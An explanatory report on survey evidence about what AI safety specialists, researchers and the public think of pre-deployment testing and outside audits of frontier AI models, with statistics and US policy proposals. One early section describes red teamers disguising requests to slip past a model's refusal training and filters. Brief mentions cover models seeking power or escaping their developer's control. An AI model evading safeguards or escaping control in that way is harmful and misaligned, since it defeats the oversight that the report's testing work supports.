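# What AI experts, AI company staff and the public think of pre-deployment testing and outside audits

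## The measures in question and the groups whose views are compared

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public can use it. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the company that built the model do part of that checking. Specialists in AI safety and governance back both measures almost unanimously. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 of them for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* and found 98% in favour. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89% of US adults supported requiring independent review before release. Company practice is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For risk assessment, which includes testing, it gave three developers a C+ and four others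 an F.

These figures are less comparable than they seem. The specialists answered a question about what companies should do, the public answered one about what the law should require, and the grades come from a panel of seven reviewers who read documents. Comparing them requires defining some terms first.

### One model, from the end of training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. When a company has just finished training one, people outside the company typically haven't used it yet, and its own staff may not know exactly what it can do.

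The company's own staff test the model first. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do a particular harmful thing, such as helping a novice through a step in making a pathogen or breaking into a mock corporate network. Usually, testers put a series of questions or scenarios to the model and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. The hard part is getting the model to show its full ability. A model trained to refuse weapons questions will fail a weapons test it could have passed, so testers may use a version without refusals and switch the filters off. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call a missed ability a false negative. Testers sometimes make the opposite error and overestimate what a model can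 do.

A company can go further and run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much the model adds to people's ability to cause harm. Other tests, which *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) calls "alignment evaluations", examine whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm.

Suppose the imagined model is very good at finding flaws in software. The company trains it to decline such requests from ordinary users and adds a filter to catch what the training misses. Red teamers then act as attackers, trying to persuade the model to comply or disguising requests so that the filter misses them. They test whether a determined user can still reach the abilities that an evaluation found in the model without these safeguards. When they succeed, engineers fix the weakness and the team tries again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute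 described such a cycle to NPR, with testing, fixes and more testing before the decision on release. Companies can use their own staff or outsiders for red teaming. The statement that the 2023 specialists judged was about external red teams.

In a third-party model audit, a body outside the company, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a commercial testing firm, examines the model. The audit's value depends heavily on terms that, for now, the company largely sets. Charnock and colleagues sort those terms into access, information and time. With black-box access, auditors send in questions and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets them see everything and retrain the model. The company may give auditors a good deal of information about the training data and its own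 test results, or almost none. Auditors may have more than 20 working days, less than a week, or no access until the model is already on the market.

"Audit" can mean checks of very different depth. A survey respondent who ticks "agree" next to "third-party model audits" could have in mind a week of typed questions, or something closer to an inspection of a bank's books. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for much more auditing, reserves the term for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that gives other people assurance. This work includes evaluation, which measures something about the model or the company, and verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's statement that its filter stops nearly every request for attack code. The paper defines four levels of assurance and places the best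 current practice at the lowest.

The company uses the test results, the red team's report and the auditors' findings to complete its pre-deployment risk assessment, a structured judgement of what harm the model could do and whether the safeguards suffice. Schuett and colleagues describe this as taking "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before deployment. The assessment also has to weigh things that no test of the model measures, such as how many people will use the model and how badly a failure would hurt them. The company can then compare the result with its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. It might release the model, hold it back, or offer it to a few vetted customers. Releases often come with a system card, the developer's own report on the model's properties and risks.

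Real releases are messier than this, with tests, repairs and outside checks running at the same time.

A governance audit instead examines the company's safety decisions and procedures. *Auditing large language models* (2023) gives governance auditors three jobs: reviewing whether the company's management structures can catch the risks of its models, creating a record of how it developed them, and mapping who is responsible for what. For the imagined release, they would want to know who signed it off, whether the red team's report reached that person, and whether anyone could have stopped it. On the last question, the Future of Life Institute finds it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. Governance auditors need access to documents, premises and staff to answer such questions, and their full report usually goes only to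 managers and directors.

A company can also audit itself through a team that reports to its board. *Auditing large language models* concludes that external audits are still necessary, because internal auditors may collude with the people they are checking and managers may ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are freer to criticise but have less access. Brundage and colleagues want outside audits to cover the whole company, partly because a model can do harm when the company uses it internally before release.

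### Should, must, and may be stopped

Surveys often do not distinguish between three claims about these measures: that companies should carry them out, that the law should require it, and that somebody should be able to stop a release that fails.

The 2023 specialists judged 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks). None of the statements included a penalty. Agreeing with a statement that leaves out the cost, the enforcer and the consequences is agreement in principle. Verasight asked about legal requirements, and separately asked whether the federal government should have authority to block a release.

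A person can reasonably accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone might want every company to test its models but oppose a law requiring it, because they think the tests are too immature to write into law. That worry has some basis, since the companies and outside evaluators in NPR's report say the science of evaluation is far from good enough to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Someone else might want compulsory audits with published results but let the company decide whether to release the model.

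A government can also stop a model without a testing law. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026, within days of the public release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive. Labs can also pause development themselves, and one of the statements put to the specialists was that they should do so if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

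American proposals from 2026 show how much the three claims can differ. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency and, generally, to carry out its recommendations before release. However, if the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead with the release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

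A draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would also require outside evaluators, but it would give the government a much narrower power to stop a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A voter who tells a pollster that the law should require outside review could favour either bill.

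### Who counts as an expert

Four groups have answered questions about these measures. Specialists work on AI safety or governance in companies, universities or civil society. AI researchers are a much larger group who publish technical papers on AI, and most of them work on neither safety nor governance. Company staff are current or former employees of the firms that build frontier models. In most polls, the public means the adults of one country.

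Headline writers use "expert" for both AI researchers and specialists in AI safety and governance. The first group may include a professor who has worked on image recognition for twenty years and never read an audit proposal, and the second a think tank lawyer who knows the audit literature well but can't train a model. Both groups are worth asking, but people often go into safety and governance because they already think AI carries risks that somebody should manage, so one would expect specialists to support testing more strongly than researchers do.

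The specialist field is also small, so some of the same people are involved in several of these sources. Stuart Russell and Robert Trager are among the respondents whom Schuett and colleagues list by name, and both sit on the panel that graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung worked on the 2023 survey and then on *Frontier AI Auditing*. This overlap is not improper, but it means that the survey, the grades and the case for auditing are not fully independent of one another.

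Specialists and company staff also overlap, since 25 of the 51 respondents in 2023 worked at AI companies. Schuett and colleagues state that the respondents do not represent their organisations. They likewise note that a text they cite by Google DeepMind's alignment team gives the team's views and lacks the company's official endorsement.

A company's official position is what it signs, publishes and lobbies for, which may differ from what its staff think. NPR reports that in September 2026 executives of six firms signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Their signatures don't show what the firms' engineers think. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that rebalancing power between evaluators and companies would take legal mandates for third-party evaluation. His comment is evidence of staff opinion, though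 from only one former employee, and doesn't show OpenAI's position.

### Samples and scores

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people, chosen mainly for their knowledge, which makes theirs a purposive sample. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, so it is possible to calculate a margin of error. This expresses how far the sample is likely to differ from the population. For Verasight's poll of 1,690 people, the textbook formula gives a margin of about 2.4 percentage points either way. Verasight states 2.8, which allows for complications such as weighting, the practice of counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education.

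Few polls are purely random, however. Verasight drew its respondents from a standing panel recruited partly through random addresses and text messages and partly through online targeting, so its margin of error is approximate. The margin-of-error formula doesn't strictly apply to a purposive sample. The quality of such a sample depends on whether the researchers picked the right people and which of them replied.

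The response rate is the share of those invited who answer. In 2023 it was 51 out of 92, or 55.4%, which is high for surveys of AI experts, but 41 people did not answer. With 51 respondents, 98% support means that all but one agreed. If all 41 nonrespondents had rejected a statement that 50 respondents supported, support among everyone invited would have been 54%. That is unlikely, since busy people ignore surveys for many reasons, but the 98% figure is a good estimate for the whole group only if those who didn't answer hold views similar to those who did.

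The 2023 survey also scored answers from -2 for "strongly disagree" through 0 for "neither agree nor disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree". The mean agreement score is the average of these numbers, excluding "I don't know" answers. If six people out of ten strongly agree, three somewhat agree and one somewhat disagrees, the total is 12 + 3 - 1 = 14 and the mean is 1.4, while the share in agreement is 90%. A mean of 1.0 could reflect 100% agreement, if everyone somewhat agrees, or 75%, if three quarters strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree. Verasight's question on independent review lists just four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, with no middle option and no "don't know". Respondents without a settled view had to choose support or opposition, and the resulting percentages do not convert into the specialists' scores.

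## Surveys of AI safety and governance specialists

Two surveys supply most of the evidence on what specialists think about testing and audits, and both are old by the standards of the field. Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the first from 26 April to 8 May 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They contacted 92 people, of whom 51 replied. To build the list, they chose sectors (AI companies, universities, civil society, and a mixed group that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some experts from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and job roles, among other things, but also considered who was available and willing to take part.

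Respondents read definitions of AGI and a few related terms, then rated up to 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, of which 30 were required. The 51 respondents gave 2,285 ratings, or about 45 each. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is roughly 15 seconds per statement, including time spent on the definitions and background questions. People can report a view they already hold in that time, but they can't work out what an audit regime would cost.

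### What the 51 respondents endorsed

On risk assessment, 47 people (92.2%) strongly agreed that labs should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before deploying powerful models. Three somewhat agreed, and one neither agreed nor disagreed.

Forty-four respondents (86.3%) strongly agreed that labs should "run evaluations to assess their models' dangerous capabilities", six somewhat agreed, and one answered "I don't know". The statement gave misuse, manipulation and power-seeking as examples.

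Forty-three people (84.3%) strongly agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Seven somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed.

Each statement therefore has 98% agreement, with mean agreement scores of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, and the audit statement has the only dissenting answer.

However, the respondents agreed with almost everything on the list. Statements averaged 85.2% agreement, only 4.5% of all ratings expressed disagreement, and all 50 mean scores were positive. Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including one about reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. The list contained no obviously bad ideas, so it's hard to tell how much of the 98% reflects a considered view on audits rather than a general readiness to approve of anything that sounds responsible. That readiness presumably raised all 50 scores, in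 which case the differences between them are more informative than any single score.

### Where support thins

The table below gives the results for the three main measures and for some statements about extending those measures or involving other parties. The last column shows how many people responded, which varies because some statements were optional.

| Labs should... | Strongly agree | Agree (total) | Disagree (total) | Don't know | Mean score | Answers |
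|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 92% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 | 51 |
| Run dangerous-capability evaluations | 86% | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.9 | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 84% | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.8 | 51 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 75% | 92% | 4% | 0% | 1.6 | 51 |
| Commission third-party governance audits | 46% | 86% | 3% | 5% | 1.3 | 37 |
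| Treat significant updates like new models | 45% | 80% | 14% | 2% | 1.1 | 51 |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 28% | 78% | 8% | 3% | 1.0 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 25% | 73% | 10% | 6% | 0.9 | 51 |
| Let researchers from other labs scrutinise models before deployment | 18% | 59% | 15% | 18% | 0.7 | 39 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 11% | 42% | 13% | 16% | 0.4 | 38 |

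Most of the gap between governance audits and model audits comes from people who agreed somewhat, instead of strongly, with governance audits. Schuett and colleagues suggest that governance audits scored lower because fewer people know about them. This may be part of the explanation, though only two of the 37 people who answered chose "I don't know", and only one disagreed. Unfamiliarity better explains the result on enterprise risk management, a method for handling all of an organisation's risks together. On that question, 13 of 51 people said they didn't know, and the researchers concede that they should have described the idea more accessibly.

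Support also depends on which outsiders examine a model before release. Third-party audits won 98% agreement, and scrutiny by a rival lab won 59%. Rivals are probably among the people best able to judge a frontier model, but they also have commercial reasons to copy it or find fault with it. That may have put respondents off, although they weren't asked for their reasons.

Support is also lower when a government is involved. Notifying a state actor scored just 0.9, although it demands less than an audit, since the company only has to send a message and nobody gains the right to examine or stop anything. Company respondents supported it less than others did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A related statement, that labs should register large training runs with "an appropriate state actor", scored 1.1. The survey deliberately left the state actor unspecified, and the paper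 suggests this may have made respondents hesitate. Naming an agency might have raised or lowered support, depending on whether respondents trusted it.

The two statements about updates and internal deployment seem especially informative because both extend pre-deployment risk assessment, which nobody opposed. The first would require a company to repeat the assessment if it significantly changed a deployed model, for example through further fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of data). Seven of the 51 respondents disagreed. The second would require a company to assess a model before its own staff used it for work such as writing code. Three of 36 disagreed. Strong agreement was 92% for risk assessment in general, 45% for the statement about updates and 28% for the one about internal deployment.

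Large majorities still agreed with both extensions, but enthusiasm dropped noticeably even though the added work would be modest. This is the closest the 2023 survey comes to measuring how support for risk assessment changes when it requires more work. The drop may also have other causes. Some respondents may think that most updates are harmless, or that internal use exposes too few people to matter.

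### From 51 people to the whole field

If the 51 respondents had been a random sample from a large population, a confidence interval would show how much chance could have affected the 98%. The usual method takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 50 of 51 in agreement, this gives a range from 94% to 102%, but a share can't exceed 100%. The method is unreliable when the sample is small and the share is close to 0% or 100%.

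Wilson's version of the interval avoids the problem. Call the observed share p and the number of respondents n, and let z be 1.96 for a 95% interval. Then:

- centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
- half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With 50 of 51 respondents agreeing, the 95% confidence interval for the share of specialists who agree runs from about 90% to 99.7%. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the result is compatible with one specialist in ten not agreeing.

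Those assumptions don't hold for a purposive sample. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, and these participants weren't chosen at random. The 54% figure is a worst case, not an estimate. It assumes that all 41 nonrespondents would have withheld agreement, which would mean that respondents and nonrespondents held almost exactly opposite views even though they were chosen from the same field in the same way.

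If half of the 41 nonrespondents agree that labs should commission audits, support among all 92 people invited is about 77%. If 33 of the 41 agree, it is 90%. For support to be much below 90%, at least a fifth of nonrespondents would have to not agree, compared with a fiftieth of respondents. That is possible, particularly if people who doubt the idea of AGI safety tended to ignore the invitation, but it would be a large difference.

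These calculations don't account for people who were never invited to take the survey. Schuett and colleagues say that their list was probably biased towards experts they knew and that they likely missed some leading ones. They suggest that future surveys also include junior researchers and people from safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power. People from those fields could be valuable respondents because many have worked under compulsory inspections and know which kinds are useful. They might favour audits more or less than AI specialists do.

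### The reviewers' objections

In May 2025 the Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the survey. The reviews include criticisms, but Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both reviewers rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second review.

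The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) lists the possible over-representation of safety-minded respondents as a key limitation of the survey. The reviewer was particularly concerned that over 40% of respondents worked at AGI labs. It isn't clear which way this would bias the result. Lab employees would be subject to the audits, which might make them less supportive, yet they agreed slightly more on average across the whole list of practices. The more basic problem is that respondents, whether or not they worked at the companies, were all chosen for knowledge that people who find the subject unimportant rarely acquire. The survey can show what this community believes, but not that informed people without a prior interest in AI risk would agree.

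The second reviewer objected that some of the statements came from what labs already did or planned to do, and that people from those labs then approved them. The objection has some merit. Schuett and colleagues cite pre-deployment risk assessments and dangerous-capability evaluations as examples of current lab practice, and third-party model audits as an example of planned practice, since OpenAI had announced that it would commission them. Governance audits, which scored lower, came from the academic literature. But incident reporting also came from the literature and scored 1.7, and respondents from outside the companies rated model audits just as highly as those inside. The origin of the statements may have raised the scores of the three main measures, but it can't account for their whole lead.

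The most serious criticism is that the statements involve no trade-offs. The first reviewer asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases, and the survey didn't measure this. Schuett and colleagues had discussed the underlying problem in the paper two years before the reviews. They suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, but considered the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because a survey can identify practices with broad support and others can then work out the details and write them into standards or laws.

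That is a reasonable defence of the design. If specialists had been split on whether labs should commission audits at all, there would have been little point in drafting audit rules on their authority. The survey found no such split among the people who answered. But the defence also limits what anyone can infer from the 98%, because on this account the respondents haven't yet answered the hard questions. The paper describes the "why", "how" and "when" of each practice as still open to debate. In the public announcement, *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues use less careful wording and write of "overwhelming support" for the practices.

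The second reviewer also doubted the paper's policy conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management. Opinions about what labs should do can't show what they are doing. The authors did have some evidence for the claim that didn't depend on the survey. They had looked through public information and found no sign that the labs had structures such as a board risk committee or a chief risk officer.

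The short audit statement doesn't define a powerful model, say how much access auditors should get or set a date. The survey paper acknowledges that some respondents may have thought of the present and others of a time when AGI is close. The statement also calls for labs to commission the audits. A lab that does so chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. To reduce this conflict of interest, Brundage and colleagues propose several rules, including disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Someone who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement could consider these measures either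 essential or needlessly bureaucratic.

On 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open, the survey team held an online workshop for the specialists it had invited, and 21 attended. Participants pointed out that there were no proper criteria for model audits. They thought that a lab might give up profit for safety only if the other labs did the same, and that some cooperation between labs could raise antitrust problems. They also worried about liability, because a risk that a lab identifies and discloses could later be used against it in court. Enforcement was a central theme in the discussion of solutions, and some participants proposed that a third party check whether labs follow best practices.

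Most of these people would probably still favour audits after weighing such costs, since they had evidently thought about them and the survey results are so lopsided. But the 2023 data don't show how many would, or how high the costs would have to be before they changed their minds.

### A survey about effectiveness

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, instead asked a broader group which measures would work. Uuk is at the Future of Life Institute, which also grades AI companies on safety. The team approached 303 experts by email and social media in August 2024, and 76 (25%) completed the questionnaire. Another 29 started but did not finish. The team cites the holiday season and the questionnaire's length as likely reasons for the low response.

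This was also a purposive sample, but the respondents were very different. AI safety experts made up 38%, and the others worked on AI in connection with critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 80% came from universities and nonprofits and only six people from industry, whereas almost half of the 2023 respondents worked at AI companies. If the 2023 respondents had rated audits highly only because so many of them worked at AI companies, one would expect low ratings here.

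The experts said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of systemic risk, meaning harm that can spread widely through society because of a model's reach or abilities. The four kinds come from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as chemical or biological weapons, and harmful bias. The experts then picked the ten measures that they thought would together reduce these risks most.

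The questionnaire was more specific about audits than the 2023 survey. It described a pre-deployment assessment that judges the model's safety or contributes to such a judgement. The auditors could be governments or independent third parties, and they would be able to fine-tune the model or use other appropriate technical means, which rules out a purely black-box audit. Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

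Under those assumptions, between 62% and 87% agreed that third-party pre-deployment audits would effectively reduce risk, depending on which of the four risks was considered. The range was 70% to 86% for pre-deployment risk assessments, which in this survey included dangerous-capability evaluations, and 63% to 83% for having outside firms check how well a company carries out its own dangerous-capability tests. Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70% to 91%. When the experts chose their ten measures, almost two thirds included third-party audits, and Uuk and colleagues put audits first in their list of eight priorities.

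The 98% and 62–87% figures come from different questions put to different people, so the gap between them does not show a decline in support. A specialist can think that a company should have its model audited and still doubt that the audit would do much to protect an election. The lower figures suggest that some specialists who favour audits expect them to help with certain risks and not others.

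Uuk and colleagues report that 98% of experts considered third-party audits technically feasible and 99% said the same of risk assessments. These figures count everyone who didn't choose "not feasible", an option meant for measures whose science was too immature for robust implementation, so some of those counted may have had no view. The figures also don't cover cost, staff or a company's willingness to cooperate. All 27 measures scored at least 91%, including unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model), which several experts described as too new to rely on.

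### What the experts wrote

Respondents were more cautious in their written comments, which run to about 120 pages, than in their ratings. The authors summarised the comments with some help from an AI model and then reviewed the summaries themselves.

Several experts noted that many risks have no standardised evaluation methods, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% feasibility figure. They also warned that audits can be flawed or biased, and that pre-deployment tests can only partly predict what will happen in the real world. Some thought audits were most useful for well-defined dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, and less useful for slow or diffuse ones. Individual experts added that audits could be burdensome and slow innovation.

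The experts disagreed about who should do the auditing. The questionnaire allowed for government auditors, but several experts suspected that governments lack the necessary knowledge of AI and preferred independent specialists. On a related proposal to have outside firms check a company's own tests, multiple experts doubted that existing evaluation firms were competent, particularly on chemical and biological risks. Some feared that the evaluations would become "rubber stamps". Others wanted a government or a group of interested parties to oversee the evaluators.

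Experts generally liked risk assessments, but their comments focused on independence. Several said an assessment's value depends heavily on who carries it out, since a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding it safe. Individual respondents also worried that assessments would miss real risks or become box-ticking.

Uuk and colleagues first surveyed 15 people to refine their list of measures. One participant wrote that third-party audits are "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that fail are kept off the market. The main questionnaire lists such thresholds as a separate measure, under which a third party would set limits on risk or capability and the company would have to halt development and deployment if a model exceeded them. Depending on the risk, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that this would be effective, somewhat fewer than for the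 audit itself. Some of the comments explain the lower figures. Experts found the right thresholds hard to define, and many doubted that companies under competitive pressure would stop.

These results depend on the assumption of a competent regulator and good execution, which excludes most of what people actually argue about, such as whether the regulator would have enough staff or the company would give auditors what they need. Several respondents complained that these assumptions were too large, and Uuk and colleagues accept that the survey may overestimate the practical impact of some measures. They also warn that someone who rates a measure as effective doesn't necessarily want it adopted, because the ratings leave out costs. Yet they also take the high ratings to suggest that regulation should mandate independent audits. This may well be the right policy, but the case for it needs to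 address costs.

### How independent the two surveys are

Audits did well in both surveys, which asked different questions of different kinds of respondents. That is reassuring, but the second survey isn't fully independent of the first. Uuk and colleagues started from a long list of candidate measures that begins with the 50 statements from 2023, almost word for word. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both papers. Lennart Heim co-wrote the first and took the second survey, and Anthony Barrett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Iason Gabriel took both surveys. The later criticism also comes from within this group, as Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who co-wrote the Unjournal's summary, was one of the 76 respondents to the second survey.

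Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and five or six shared names can't produce a result like 98%. A deeper similarity between the two surveys may be the measures they asked about. Both drew their lists from company practice and the governance literature, where testing and auditing are the standard proposals. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorted the measures in 13 documents on AI risk and found testing and auditing in 12 of them, more than any other category. The paper cautions that how often a measure appears doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how widely companies have adopted it. Specialists read and often write these documents, so it would be surprising if they rejected the most common recommendation.

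Non-response is also a bigger problem in the second survey. Even for the risk where 87% of respondents agreed on audits, those who agreed were only about 22% of the 303 experts approached. The views of most of the others are unknown. The authors suspect that the experts most worried about AI were more likely to finish the survey.

### After 2024

A limited search found no specialist survey from 2025 or 2026 with questions about audits, though one may exist. The closest match is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks by likelihood and severity, and judged who was most vulnerable to them and who was most responsible for addressing them.

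These ratings bear on audits only indirectly. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. This is consistent with wanting both company testing and outside oversight, but also with many other policies. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) within five years. With "pragmatic" mitigations in place, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Many experts apparently expect realistic safeguards to help but not to be enough, much as some of the 2024 respondents said of audits.

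The latest direct evidence on audits dates from August 2024, when the current models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and their contemporaries. In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had announced a plan to commission audits, but they found no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so their respondents were mostly endorsing something they had not yet seen done. Models have since become far more capable, which has probably strengthened most specialists' support for checking them. Specialists have also had time to watch real audits, with short deadlines and restricted access, and some may now think audits can achieve less.

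## Surveys of AI researchers at large, and their differences from the public

The 98% agreement that Schuett and colleagues found comes from people who work on AI safety or governance. It is hard to tell whether AI researchers at large are as close to unanimous. Much larger surveys cover researchers who mostly work on other things, but none of those discussed here appears to include a question about whether companies should test models for dangerous abilities before release or let outsiders audit them.

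Four surveys asked about subjects related to pre-deployment testing and outside audits, but not about those practices directly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) asked how much priority safety research deserves, whether institutions should review risky work before publishing it, and whom researchers trust to shape AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, compared experts and ordinary adults on regulation and on confidence in companies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London (UCL), asked about benefits, worries and responsibility. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked about safeguards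 and regulation, but only for AI systems that can perceive and feel.

| Survey | Fielded | Researchers who answered | How the team found them | Public sample for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | 524 | Papers at two leading machine learning conferences | 2,000 US adults, 2018 |
| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 582 | Papers at leading AI venues | 825 US adults, May 2024 |
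| O’Donovan and colleagues (UCL) | June–July 2024 | 4,260, worldwide | AI papers on a preprint server | UK adults, 2023 |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | Aug–Oct 2024 | 1,013, all in the US | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences | 5,410 US adults, Aug 2024 |

Pew's "AI experts" include some people who would also count as specialists, because the 21 conferences it drew on covered policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research.

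Response rates were low. Zhang and colleagues heard from 17% of the 3,030 people they contacted. They looked up a random sample of 446 nonrespondents and found that they were more senior than respondents on average, with more citations, and that fewer of them were current PhD students. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the questionnaire, but their analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The standard margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.5 percentage points, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the other 96% hold different views. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection by people who find such questions interesting.

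### Safety research and review before publication

In 2019, 68% of the researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues said AI safety research should have higher priority, though only 15% called themselves "very familiar" with it. The questionnaire described this research as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so someone who builds image classifiers for hospitals could support it without having any view on who should check a frontier model.

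In a similar survey in 2016, 47% of respondents had wanted safety to get more priority. Opinion may well have changed by 2019, but the definition of safety work had changed too. The 2016 definition covered only work aimed primarily at reducing risks rather than improving what AI can do, and gave research on long-term existential risks as one example. The 2019 version dropped that example and defined safety work by goals that almost any engineer would accept.

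Another 2019 question, about "pre-publication review", comes closer to pre-deployment risk assessment. The questionnaire described this as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion would include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and potentially lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that machine learning institutions should do this, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat.

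In 2023, 98% of the specialists endorsed a very similar practice, reviewing research for potential harms before publication. The 39-point gap between these two results is probably the best available clue to how closely the specialists' answers match the views of the wider field.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the margin of error on the 59% is about four points. Non-response is also an unlikely explanation. If all 524 respondents answered this question, and all of the roughly 2,500 people who ignored the survey would have agreed, support among everyone contacted would be about 93%, still below the specialists' figure.

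The questions differed, however. Zhang and colleagues told respondents to consider the cost, including researchers' time, while the 2023 statements didn't mention costs. Their proposal covered universities as well as firms, and 80% of the respondents worked in academia, so most were judging a duty that would fall on them and their colleagues, whereas the specialists were judging a duty for a few companies, where about half of them worked. The 2019 survey also took place three years before ChatGPT, when many researchers had less reason to think their work could do harm. These differences could plausibly explain a large part of the 39-point difference, though I'd be surprised if they explained all of it.

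Zhang and colleagues also found that researchers who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were significantly more likely to support the review. This is consistent with specialists being nearly unanimous partly because people already concerned about the risks are more likely to become specialists. But reading about the risks may also persuade people who started out neutral.

Unlike an audit, pre-publication review is done by the authors themselves, so someone can favour an hour's serious discussion among colleagues and still not want outsiders to examine the work.

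The 2019 respondents seemed willing to let institutions hold models back. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said they must always share the trained model. OpenAI had recently released GPT-2, a text-generating system, in stages, withholding the full version for months because of concerns about malicious use. Most researchers evidently didn't think authors have an absolute duty to release a model, so a delay for testing wouldn't break a rule they care about.

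### Whom researchers and the public trust

Support for an audit may depend on who carries it out, and researchers and the US public trusted quite different institutions. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to imagine that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how much they trusted each to act in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The figures for the public come from similar questions about confidence in organisations to develop or manage AI.

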